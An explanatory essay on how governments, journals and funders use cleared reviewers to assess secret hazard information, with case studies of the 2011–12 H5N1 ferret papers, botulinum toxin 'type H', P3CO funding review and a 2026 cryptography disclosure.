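# Cleared reviewers and trusted intermediaries for assessing secret hazard information

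## Why some hazards are assessed in secret, and who does it

Some dangers are hard to describe in full without helping someone cause them. A government, company or scientific journal that learns of such a danger will often show the details to a few trusted people and give everyone else only their conclusion. These reviewers may be scientists on an advisory board, a journal's referees, members of a legislature, or government testers of AI models. Everyone else has to decide how much to rely on the conclusion without seeing what it is based on.

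On December 2, 2026, for example, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. They named no algorithm and said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse also declined to name the algorithms and said the British had learned of the discovery from their US partner through classified channels. A bank's security staff therefore had to rely on two governments' statements that a weakness existed, because they could not examine it themselves.

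### What makes information hazardous

This kind of danger is usually called an "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False information can also do damage, but the remedy is to correct it in public. With an information hazard, the better founded the claim is, the stronger the reason to withhold it. People usually show that a claim is well founded by publishing the evidence and letting others attack it, but in this case publishing the evidence causes the harm.

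Bostrom sorted hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard is specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without specifics, because a capable person can work them out. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb. Sometimes it is enough help just to show that something is possible. After the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, every government could start its own program knowing that a fission weapon worked.

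An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm must search among many possible methods, and experts who publicly express concern about one of them shorten that search. In Bostrom's example, a public effort to defend against viral attacks may signal to an adversary that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives.

What an intermediary can do depends on the type of hazard. Redaction, the removal of dangerous details from a document before its release, suits a data hazard because an author can often delete the sequence or blueprint and keep the argument. It helps much less with an idea hazard, where the public most wants to know whether something can be done, and confirming that it can is itself dangerous. With an attention hazard, even the news that a secret review is under way can be a clue. Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression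 often backfires because an adversary who notices the effort infers that the idea is valuable. His example was Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Bostrom's paper only catalogues these harms, though. It doesn't estimate how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of openness. A reader can accept every definition in it and still think that officials keep far too much secret.

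### How secrecy works in practice

Many of the best-documented cases are American, so the American rules are the most useful to know. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, presidents have set most of these rules by executive order, and Congress has legislated on particular aspects. The main text is *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009 and federal regulations still cited in August 2026.

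Under that order, an official may classify information only if its release could reasonably lead to damage to national security, and only if the official can identify or describe the damage. The severity of the damage sets the level:

- Confidential, for "damage"
- Secret, for "serious damage"
- Top Secret, for "exceptionally grave damage"

An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, or choose the lower level if the doubt is about the level. The official also sets a date or event for declassification, normally within ten years and at most twenty-five, with exceptions for matters such as the identity of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. The order applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. On that wording, a discovery that a company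 makes with its own staff and money cannot be classified merely because it is dangerous.

To read classified information, a person must meet three conditions. An agency must have judged the person eligible, which is what people ordinarily mean by a security clearance. The person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. The person must also have a "need to know", which the White House defined as a determination within the executive branch that the recipient requires specific information to perform or assist in an authorized governmental function. A cleared cryptographer therefore cannot read about a broken cipher out of professional concern unless an official decides that the government's work requires it. The same rule applies when the government's own conduct is in question, so the government controls who can see the classified information needed to judge that conduct.

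For exceptionally vulnerable information, a few senior officials can set up a special access program, which adds restrictions beyond those ordinarily required at its classification level and keeps the number of readers small. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the classification system, normally has access to these programs, but an agency head may limit it to the office's director and one other employee, or in extremely sensitive cases to the director alone. The order also allows an agency head to disclose classified information to people without a clearance in an emergency involving an imminent threat to life or the defense of the homeland.

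Nuclear secrets come under a different law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which created the present rules for Restricted Data. The US Code of Federal Regulations defines this category as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that officials have removed from the category. Ordinary classification begins with an official's decision, but the Energy Department considers Restricted Data to be "born classified". The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) explained this phrase as meaning that the data are secret from the moment they exist, without an official's decision or even any government involvement. On this reading, a physicist with no grant, contract or clearance could produce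 secret data through independent work.

Under the present rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data counts as classified until the Energy Department's Director of the Office of Classification rules on it. If a private person produced it without a government contract, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must make the determination in writing and may not delegate the task. The director must consider whether release would help terrorists or aspiring nuclear states, and whether it would benefit public discussion, education and economic growth. As with the executive order, significant doubt counts against classifying. But Restricted Data has no automatic expiry. In *A Classification Overview of Restricted Data (RD) and Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* (2010), the Department of Energy tells staff that even a document stamped with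 a declassification date still needs a review.

The nuclear rules also include a "no comment" policy. If people with access see something in the open literature that they suspect is Restricted Data, they must not confirm or expand upon its classification or technical accuracy. This is reasonable, because an expert who corrects one article and ignores the next reveals a good deal to an attentive reader. But it also means that some of the people best able to correct a mistaken public account are legally barred from doing so.

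Outside government, secrecy rests on agreement. Firms protect what they know with nondisclosure agreements, as Bostrom noted, along with physical security and pay schemes that discourage staff from leaving. Journals ask referees to keep manuscripts confidential. Under an embargo, people receive information early if they promise not to publish it before a set date. Computer security researchers use embargoes to give software makers time to repair flaws. Such promises bind only the people who make them, and breaking one usually leads to a lawsuit or a loss of future access, whereas leaking classified information can lead to prison. But private holders of secrets don't have to follow anything like the executive order's levels, time limits or appeals. They decide what is secret and for how long, within the limits of the contract and the general law.

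### From the holder to the public

The process follows the same steps whatever its legal form. A *holder* is the person, company or agency that has the secret and controls access to it. Someone, often the holder, selects *intermediaries* to examine the secret on behalf of others. Intermediaries whom a government has vetted to see classified information are *cleared reviewers*. The intermediaries see some part of the secret under *access terms*, which set what they may look at, for how long, with which tools, and what they may publish afterwards. They then reach a *verdict*, and the public hears some version of it.

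The process can fail at the start if the holder submits nothing for review. Nobody outside knows there was anything to review, so nobody complains. A secret can also have several holders, each able to block its release. The National Research Council found in 1995 that the Energy Department had released the full list of past US nuclear test explosions but could not get the Defense Department's agreement to release the yields of tests after 1962.

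The holder of secret hazard information can determine a review's conclusion in advance by choosing reviewers who already share its view, or whose income or continued access depends on its goodwill. Even a scrupulous selector has few candidates, because reviewers must both understand the subject and satisfy the security rules. People who meet both requirements have often spent their careers inside the institutions they would be judging.

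Limited access is probably the easiest failure for an outsider to overlook. A reviewer who gets a summary instead of the data, or an afternoon instead of a month, can report honestly on what they saw and still miss a flaw that was in the raw measurements or would have appeared only if someone reran the test. A distinguished name on the report makes this worse, because readers will assume that such a person saw everything.

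Reviewers can also be mistaken, as referees of open papers often are, and far fewer people are in a position to notice. They may also answer a narrower question than the public has in mind. Whether a claim is true, whether it is dangerous, and whether the danger outweighs the value of publishing are separate questions, and a mathematician or virologist has no special authority on the last. The 2026 statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" is consistent with a threat that arrives slowly or is immediate for only a few targets.

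The public version comes last, and the holder often controls its wording. An editor can remove the reviewers' doubts along with the dangerous details, and readers cannot tell which of the two a gap used to contain. The public version may also have too little detail to act on, or it may reveal more than intended. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, by the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026), recounts that soon after the encryption warning, people were inferring the weak algorithm from the official advice.

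### Is the secrecy worth it?

The argument for secrecy is strongest when attackers can use the details at once and defenders need years to respond, as when a country changes its encryption. Martin reported that Britain's timetable gives even its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030, so a working attack published today could stay useful for years. Secrecy in such a case gives defenders time, though perhaps not much. Bostrom raised the possibility that a leading military power cannot keep its weapons secret more than about one generation ahead of its enemies. The case for secrecy is much weaker if a rival is likely to find the same thing next month, and whoever holds the information is often badly placed to judge how close rivals are.

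But people make mistakes and protect themselves, and secrecy hides both. The rule-makers knew officials might be tempted to use it this way. The White House order bars officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. The nuclear regulations repeat those bans and also prohibit withholding information that concerns only the physical environment or public or worker health and safety.

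Enforcing the bans is harder, because a person generally has to see the information to know it was hidden for a bad reason. The order encourages authorized holders to challenge classifications they think are improper, promises them protection from retribution, and lets them appeal to an interagency panel. Outsiders can request a declassification review and appeal to the same panel, but they must make their case without having read the document. The panel's members are all federal officers or employees, and an agency head who loses can appeal to the President.

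Government employees used the procedure to bring hundreds of challenges in 2017, and 8% succeeded, according to oversight office figures reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2018). This is good evidence that officials sometimes classify things they should not and that colleagues sometimes get them to stop, but poor evidence of how often that happens overall, since the challenges came mostly from a few agencies and employees who expect to lose may never file one. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 lists overclassification among the board's main concerns.

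Secrecy also keeps defenders from getting details they need, and would do so even if every classifier were honest and competent. Soghoian argued that silence about the encryption weaknesses was producing panic, which could lead to rushed upgrades that knock important systems offline. The experts who could have calmed people were, as Soghoian understood it, sworn to secrecy and at risk of losing further access if they spoke. Soghoian proposed that the government brief cryptographers and allow them to talk, which would keep the intermediaries but loosen the terms of their access.

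## The biosecurity board and the H5N1 flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is a panel of outside experts that advises the US government on dual-use research, meaning research intended to be beneficial whose results could also be used to cause harm. In the autumn of 2011, it reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu, and its members agreed unanimously that neither should appear in full. After a second review four months later, in March 2012, they unanimously supported publishing one in full and voted 12 to 6 to publish the other. Several members then testified, wrote or gave interviews about the reversal, so outsiders know much more about this secret review than about most.

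### The papers and the board

H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it have died. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp 2012) noted that this figure is disputed because it leaves out infected people who never see a doctor. Before 2011, scientists did not know whether the virus could spread easily among mammals. Then a team led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and another led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin each produced altered viruses that passed through the air between ferrets. Flu in ferrets resembles human flu in some respects. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted one to *Nature*.

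Accounts differ on how the papers reached the board. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, a scholarly history, says the journals' editors asked the board for an opinion. But Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who was on the board at the time, wrote in *H5N1* (2014) that the manuscripts went first to the White House National Security Staff. The staff took its concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services, which then asked the board for advice. Ehrlich's version fits better with how the board worked. Paul Keim, its acting chair, got a laugh when he told senators that it did whatever the administration asked and nothing else (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Biological Security*, 2012).

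The board's members were scientists, lawyers, public health experts and journal editors. According to Holtcamp, they held Secret clearances. They could only advise, and the journals had no legal duty to follow their advice. They reported to the government through Amy Patterson, the NIH's associate director for science policy, so the agency that had paid for the research also organized its review. Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that funded the two studies, sat on the board without a vote.

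### The advice of December 2011

In autumn 2011 the board's members received the two manuscripts with the experimental details still in them, and they spoke with both lead authors. Ehrlich recalled that a working group and the full board spent hundreds of hours on the papers, all in closed session. Keim later said the deadline had been too tight for so much work.

The board's members explained their reasoning in a January 2012 article in *Science*, reprinted with the main official statements in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They judged the potential harm to be of "unusually high magnitude" and greater than the benefit of publishing everything. They mainly feared that a person, group or government would use the details to make a similar virus. They also worried about accidents. Butler and Ledford reported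 in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board expected full publication to draw more laboratories into the work, which would make an escape more likely.

The board therefore recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In Bostrom's terms, it tried to withhold the data hazard but release the idea hazard. It had little choice about the idea, because Fouchier had already announced the result at a flu conference, and *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* describes how the press seized on his description of the virus as probably among the most dangerous anyone could make. The members also thought that health authorities needed to know that H5N1 could spread this way, so that they could prepare for such a virus to arise naturally.

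According to *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (Keim 2012), the board unanimously opposed full publication, then split over whether to recommend publishing redacted papers. Holtcamp reported that all 23 members voted for redaction, but Keim is the better witness because he chaired the board. Since everyone opposed full publication, the members who voted against redaction presumably wanted nothing published at all.

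The health department accepted the advice and passed it to the authors and editors. The NIH announced the recommendation on December 20, 2011, and the board's members called it unprecedented in the life sciences.

### The plan to share the full text with a few

The proposal to redact the papers came with a government promise to build a secure system for giving the full text to people with a legitimate need for it. Laboratories that track flu in birds and people, for example, might need the omitted details to recognize a dangerous strain. *Science* made its cooperation conditional on such a system. According to Holtcamp, the journal wanted a "written, transparent plan" under which every responsible scientist who requested the information for their work could get it.

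Nobody produced a system for sharing the details removed from the flu papers with only qualified recipients. In February 2012 a group of experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) considered what such a system would require. Someone would have to decide who qualified and which organization controlled access. That organization would then have to send the details securely to laboratories in many countries and trust all of them to keep the secret. The group concluded that nobody could set this up quickly. Its more basic objection was that the research methods were already in wide use, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out the removed details.

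If the second objection is correct, it counts against redaction no matter how good the distribution system is. But it applies only to knowledgeable scientists. Redaction could still have stopped less skilled people, and the experts did not estimate how many would-be attackers were in each group.

Export law was another obstacle. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) mentions US and Dutch rules on exporting sensitive information, and Ehrlich recalled that the Dutch government invoked European export law before the second review. The biologist Ron Atlas pointed out to Holtcamp that the United States cannot classify foreign research, so classifying the papers would not have solved the problem.

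Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp more plainly that there was no good international mechanism for getting the details to those who needed them, and that "no agency was willing to take it on". This suggests that the plan failed partly because officials declined to do the work. It's fair to call the plan unworkable in the few months available, but it's much less certain that it was unworkable in principle. The board didn't think it was. In March 2012 all its members, including those who disagreed about the papers, still said such a system was critically needed.

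### The Geneva meeting

The 22 WHO experts met in Geneva on February 16 and 17, 2012. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) lists among them Fouchier and Kawaoka, representatives of the institute that had funded them, editors from *Science* and *Nature*, several international flu experts, and a member of the NSABB. Countries where H5N1 was circulating also sent representatives. The participants read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security, and the two teams summarized their work. The WHO asked the group to leave aside the wider social debate and find practical answers on who should see the findings and what should happen to the viruses.

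They agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers because public health workers urgently needed the results. Most favored publishing the papers in full after a delay, during which the WHO and others would explain the research to the public and review its safety. They also backed extending the 60-day pause in such experiments that Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had agreed to in January. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* records that the pause lasted about a year.

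Keiji Fukuda, a WHO assistant director-general, told reporters that two of the Americans, Keim and Fauci, had not supported full publication. Fauci's dissent complicates the later charge that the NIH steered the board toward publishing. The government had asked the journals in December to cut parts of the work, and in February Fauci, whose institute had paid for it, still opposed printing all of it.

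The WHO group in Geneva reached the opposite view from the board partly because it had seen more information. *Dual Use Research of Concern* (Patterson, 2012), a set of slides for a meeting of university research administrators, lists new material that the group received: additional data and clarifications from the flu researchers, and unpublished information about the spread of the virus.

But the group also had different interests and a different task from the board, which had begun with the danger of misuse. The WHO was responsible for flu surveillance, which depends on countries handing over samples of their viruses. WHO members had adopted an agreement only in May 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, under which countries would provide samples and share in the benefits of research on them. Both teams had worked from viruses that came through the WHO's network, and a country that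 had supplied samples might well resent an American decision to hide the results. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP News that the WHO's wish to protect this fragile agreement, together with the heavy presence of scientists, would tilt the group against restrictions. He added that how much safety is enough is a question of values for society, not for experts with a stake in the answer.

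### The meeting of March 29 and 30

After the Geneva meeting, Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their manuscripts. The most important clarification concerned Fouchier's virus, which, according to Patterson's slides, was not highly lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air. Fauci told the Senate committee that many people had wrongly believed it killed those animals. The board's members may have believed this too, since they had written in January that one of the airborne viruses had kept its high pathogenicity, or capacity to cause severe disease.

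The health department then recalled the board and asked whether the results should be communicated "and if so, to what extent". This wording allowed for redaction, but Maher reported in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that officials had essentially ruled it out because they thought it too difficult to implement, so members had to choose between full publication and none.

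The meeting lasted a day and a half. Members read the revised papers and questioned the authors, spending more than two hours with Fouchier. A third scientist, who collaborated with both teams, explained how the findings could help surveillance. The board also consulted public health officials, journal editors and security experts, and considered the views of the Dutch and Japanese governments.

Members then heard the unpublished epidemiological information. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) describes it only as new information on the epidemiology and natural evolution of the virus in the field. The board wrote that this information strengthened the case for knowing specific mutations, because such knowledge might improve surveillance, but readers could not judge how much weight the information deserved. CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012),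 published on the day of the vote, noted that the board had not elaborated on the new evidence.

The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for senior US officials, and the National Counterterrorism Center gave the board its classified briefing on the risk of misuse and the international political effects of the decision. Keim told the senators that the briefers were quite confident that publishing would add little risk and that refusing to publish would have serious political consequences. Asked what those were, he said that international projects to control flu rested on fragile agreements, which the intelligence agencies thought a refusal would damage.

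The members could not check any of this, because the briefing was at the Secret level and the supporting information, they learned, was classified higher. Most were academic scientists, and in Keim's words they "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith". The public was relying on the board as its intermediary, but on this point the board was relying on another intermediary and had seen only its conclusion. Keim still thought the briefing greatly affected the members' deliberations and the outcome.

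At the end of the first day, the government released a new policy requiring federal agencies to review the research they fund on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1. The board cited the policy in its recommendations because it meant that agencies should review future experiments of this kind long before a manuscript reached a journal.

The members then voted unanimously that Kawaoka's revised paper should appear in full. Twelve of the 18 voting members favored communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, though "not as currently written", and the other six were opposed. The board asked for scientific clarifications and warned that the paper must not include additional information that would help someone make a virus both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between mammals.

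The two sides disagreed about a fact as well as about how much risk to accept. The majority wrote that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that both spread through the air and was highly pathogenic. The minority wrote that the mutations in Fouchier's paper appeared to produce a virus that spread through the air and seemed as pathogenic as the original. Both sides had read the same manuscript and questioned the same author. Keim attributed some of the difficulty to the small number of ferrets in the experiments. Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, told the senators that the altered virus still killed ferrets when placed directly into their airways, as natural H5N1 does, and that no public evidence showed it would be milder in people. The finding about airborne infection was therefore real and relevant, but it did not settle how dangerous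 the virus was.

On April 20, NIH director Francis Collins announced that the health secretary and the NIH agreed with the board. He mentioned the clarifications but left out the board's warning about additional information. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on May 2, and *Science* later published Fouchier's.

### Osterholm's letter and the NIH's reply

On April 12 Michael Osterholm, a board member who directs an infectious disease research center at the University of Minnesota, sent Patterson a six-page letter and copied the rest of the board. The letter leaked the next day. Osterholm had voted for Kawaoka's paper and against Fouchier's. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (CIDRAP News, 2012) gives the fullest account. Osterholm's center publishes CIDRAP News, but the article quotes the letter at length and matches Maher's report in *Nature*.

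Osterholm wrote that the agenda and choice of speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", while adding that this did not imply a sinister motive. In Osterholm's view, officials were looking for a way out of a difficult situation more than for a careful weighing of risks and benefits. Several of the complaints were specific:

- The experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves and had a stake in the decision.
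- Nobody from frontline H5N1 surveillance came to say whether the data would help them.
- The classified briefing, which Osterholm called "useless", did not cover irresponsible researchers repeating the experiments in unsafe laboratories.

Osterholm also disclosed that Fouchier had told the meeting about a further finding, not in the manuscript, that raised the same problem. In this view, the board's decision to rule out redaction had only postponed the question until the next paper.

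Patterson replied on April 25. CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012) quotes the central denial, that there was "no 'right answer'" toward which the NIH had tried to steer the board. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) covers the rest of the reply. Patterson said that staff had sent members a draft agenda on March 21 and that a search of their email had found no comment from Osterholm. Patterson also said that the board's members were experts chosen to give impartial advice, and that surveillance was represented by an official from the US Department of Agriculture and a WHO assistant director-general, whom CIDRAP News identified as Fukuda. Patterson could not discuss the contents of the briefing but reported that many members had found it "thorough and helpful".

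Osterholm said the NIH had ignored recommendations for disinterested experts to invite, but Patterson said it had received no such recommendations. The published accounts don't settle this, though their correspondence presumably could.

Some of Patterson's answers are stronger than others. The complaint about the agenda is weaker because Osterholm did not object to it beforehand. But Fukuda was a poor choice to answer a charge of one-sidedness, because he had announced in February that the WHO's experts preferred full publication. Patterson's appeal to the members' own expertise is also only partly convincing. Keim told the senators that the board was independent partly because its members came from outside the small field of influenza research. Because they were outsiders, they needed specialists to tell them how easily someone could repeat this work.

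Keim's testimony, a day after Patterson's reply, supported much of the letter. Keim agreed that the witness list was biased, because the main speakers were the investigators, who wanted their work in prestigious journals. Keim did not think this had misled the members, who were used to questioning other scientists' claims. But they could not question the classified briefing in the same way, because by Keim's own account they could not examine the evidence behind its conclusions. Keim thought that boards might have to accept such summaries. Fauci disagreed with Osterholm's criticism of the briefing and expressed a great deal of trust in the Director of National Intelligence. That trust may be reasonable, but it is trust in the intelligence agencies' judgment, and the board adds no check on it.

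Ehrlich, who also voted against Fouchier's paper, later wrote that secrecy had damaged the board in another way. Commentators who had not read the manuscripts made wrong assumptions about them, and some leaks misrepresented the discussions. Members could not correct these errors without breaking their promise of confidentiality. Ehrlich proposed replacing the board with a presidential commission that had its own staff and budget and could call its own meetings. The agency that had funded the research under review would have only a limited part in the discussion.

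### What changed the votes

In its public statement, the NSABB (2012) attributed its change of position to additional information that had "changed the Board's risk/benefit calculation". Berns told Holtcamp that "the truth" was that redaction could not be made to work. Both explanations could be right, and the vote totals alone are not enough to tell them apart. A member who preferred redaction to full publication, and full publication to none, would have voted against full publication in November and for it in March, once redaction was no longer an option, without having changed their mind about the danger.

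Officials ruled out redaction for both papers, and the board heard the same briefing about both, yet six members approved Kawaoka's paper and rejected the other. The contents plainly mattered to those six. They considered Kawaoka's paper less immediately useful to an attacker because his team had worked with less virulent strains.

The unanimous vote on Kawaoka's paper is harder to explain by new facts. The main clarification Patterson listed was about Fouchier's virus, but the board moved further on Kawaoka's paper, from unanimous opposition to unanimous approval. Additional data in the revised text or the unpublished field evidence may have persuaded some members. The classified briefing may have persuaded others, but probably not Osterholm, who thought it useless and voted for the paper anyway. A simpler explanation is that the board had lost its middle option. Members who had wanted parts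 of the paper cut now had to choose between printing it whole and suppressing it, and all of them preferred to print it.

The votes of the twelve members who approved Fouchier's paper are the hardest to interpret. They had received a real correction about how lethal the virus was, and intelligence officials had also told them that refusal would be harmful. Keim, who stressed that the majority were "clearly still troubled" by the research, cited both the new information and the new government policy as reasons for the shift. Losing the option of redaction probably did more to change the result than the board's public statement suggests. The board's published findings record no March vote on whether members would still have chosen redaction if it had been available, so they don't show how much more.

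## Confidential review by journals and research funders

The government asked a national board for advice on the H5N1 papers. Almost every other paper on a dangerous microbe is reviewed for security only by the journal that receives it, if at all. Agencies that fund such research can also review it before it starts. Editors and funders consult people in confidence, and outsiders usually learn even less about these reviews than they did about the board's.

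### How a journal screens a paper

After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, some politicians and scientists asked whether published research might help terrorists. In January 2003 the National Academy of Sciences held a one-day workshop on the question, and a group of editors, scientists and officials met separately the next day. The result was the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). Its 32 signers included the editors of *Science* and *Nature*, as well as officials from the White House science office and the Energy Department.

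The signers agreed that an editor will occasionally conclude that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefit, and that such a paper "should be modified, or not be published". They also promised to print papers in enough detail for others to reproduce the work. An editor can't always keep both commitments, because an attacker often needs the same details as another laboratory. The group admitted that it could not yet define dangerous information and left journals to design their own procedures. Hagmann reports in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* that some people saw the statement as an attempt to pre-empt heavy-handed government regulation.

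Typically, an author, referee or editor notices that a manuscript could be misused. The editor then asks one or more security specialists for advice and decides whether to publish the paper, ask for changes or reject it. *Environmental Health Perspectives*, for instance, began checking papers for possible misuse in 2009, and in 2010 told authors it would seek extra expert advice if its editors had concerns. The editor usually chooses the advisers, keeps their advice confidential and can overrule them.

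Few life sciences journals had a written policy on dual-use papers when the bioethicist David Resnik and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 400. Holtcamp reported that 155 replied, of which 7.7% (about 12 journals) had such a policy and 5.8% (about nine) had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. These low figures don't show that virology journals were unprepared, because a random sample includes many journals that would rarely receive a paper on a dangerous microbe. The second figure is probably too low, since editors can only count papers they recognize as dual-use, and one editor had handled such papers without ever having heard the term.

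Authors may be no better at spotting the problem. *Why has not there been more research of concern?* cites many empirical studies in which few practicing scientists knew that others could use their work destructively. Scientists who do know this still have a conflict of interest when judging their own work. For both reasons, a University of Maryland center proposed independent review by people with scientific and security expertise.

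Even when someone raises a concern about a paper, journals usually publish it in full. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function Research of Concern* attributes this partly to a 1985 presidential directive that left US fundamental research with two options, open publication or classification. Editors have almost always published worrying virus papers, usually after asking the authors for more detail about laboratory safety and security, and often with an editorial on the work's scientific value. Readers can then tell that the editors considered the risk, but they learn nothing about rejected papers, whose authors can still send them to another journal or post them online.

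### The botulinum toxin with a secret gene

The 1985 directive does not stop researchers from voluntarily leaving something out of a paper, and in October 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of California's public health department did so. They had studied a bacterium from an infant with botulism, the paralytic disease caused by botulinum toxins, the most poisonous substances known. The only drug that lessens the symptoms is antitoxin, a preparation of antibodies, and scientists classify the toxins by which antitoxin neutralizes them. Scientists already knew of seven types, A to G, and had found the last about four decades earlier. The infant's bacterium made a type B toxin and a second toxin that the existing antitoxins did not appear to stop. Barash and Arnon called the second one type H.

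Barash and Arnon reported a form of botulinum toxin that apparently had no treatment. If they were right, anyone who could make the toxin from its genetic sequence would have had an untreatable poison. They consulted federal officials and published their findings without the sequence of the toxin gene, which they planned to withhold until an effective antitoxin existed. In Bostrom's terms, they held back the data hazard but created an attention hazard by announcing that such a toxin existed.

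For a time, other laboratories could not test the claim. Once outside scientists could examine the gene, the toxin looked much less novel. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a 2018 review, describes it as a hybrid. The part that binds to nerve cells is about 84% identical to a known type A toxin, and the part that does the damage inside the cell is about 80% identical to a known type F toxin. An expert who saw those figures in 2013 would have had good reason to retest type A antitoxin more thoroughly.

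Later tests showed that existing antitoxins did neutralize the new toxin. The first researchers had failed to neutralize it with a laboratory antitoxin at up to 595 times the amount of toxin. According to *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*, other researchers succeeded with a combination of type A and type B antitoxins at ratios between 20 and 200 to one. The original bacterium produced two toxins at once, which was one difficulty. In *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA from a Genetically Modified Clostridium botulinum Strain*, Pellett, Tepp and colleagues (2016) described purifying the new toxin from an altered strain, more than two years after the first report. By then many scientists called the toxin "FA", after its two relatives, instead of "type H".

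So the secrecy made it harder to discover that the main reason for it was mistaken. Meanwhile, doctors and emergency planners had to take seriously the claim that no antitoxin could treat the toxin. There was still some reason for caution. According to the 2018 review, antitoxins neutralize this toxin between 20 and more than 500 times less efficiently than they neutralize standard toxins, so treating the victims of an attack might have required far larger doses of a scarce drug. Withholding the sequence was defensible given what was known in October 2013. Announcing a new, untreatable type before an independent laboratory had repeated the antitoxin tests was harder to defend. A laboratory could have done those tests under a confidentiality agreement, without publishing the sequence.

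### The committee that did not name its members

A funding agency can intervene earlier than a journal. By the time a journal receives a paper, the dangerous virus or toxin may already exist, and several people may know how to make it. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments, which give a microbe new or stronger traits, if they were expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily spread. The pause ended after the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review system in 2017, usually known as P3CO, for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight".

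Under P3CO, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the NIH that paid for most of this research, first had ordinary peer reviewers judge a proposal's scientific merit. NIAID staff then decided whether the work also needed review by a committee from across the health department. If it did, the researchers could either proceed to that review or change or remove the experiments that required it. The committee received a risk-benefit analysis and a plan for reducing the risks, then advised NIAID on whether to fund the work.

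The committee reviewed only four projects before the system ended. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page from the office in the health department that coordinated the committee, gives the outcomes:

- NIAID referred two bird flu projects in 2018. The committee found both acceptable with changes, and NIAID released the money in 2019.
- NIAID referred one project in 2019 and another in 2024. The committee found the parts that would enhance a pathogen unacceptable as proposed, and NIAID did not fund those parts.

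The committee therefore turned down half of what it saw, which is some evidence that it did not approve projects automatically. It is harder to know whether it saw every project it should have. NIH officials told Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents covered by its dual-use rules. Most of these would not have met the narrower definition for the committee's review, so a total of four could be correct. But the agency that wanted to fund the research decided which projects to refer, and outsiders could not check the ones it did not refer.

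The public first learned of the two approvals, for the laboratories of Kawaoka and Fouchier, from a 2019 news report in *Science*. The two researchers' papers had started the H5N1 dispute. Thomas Inglesby and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch attacked the nondisclosure in the *Washington Post*. The health department and the NIH soon publicized the two projects, but they did not release the risk reviews, according to a later *Science* article excerpted in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*.

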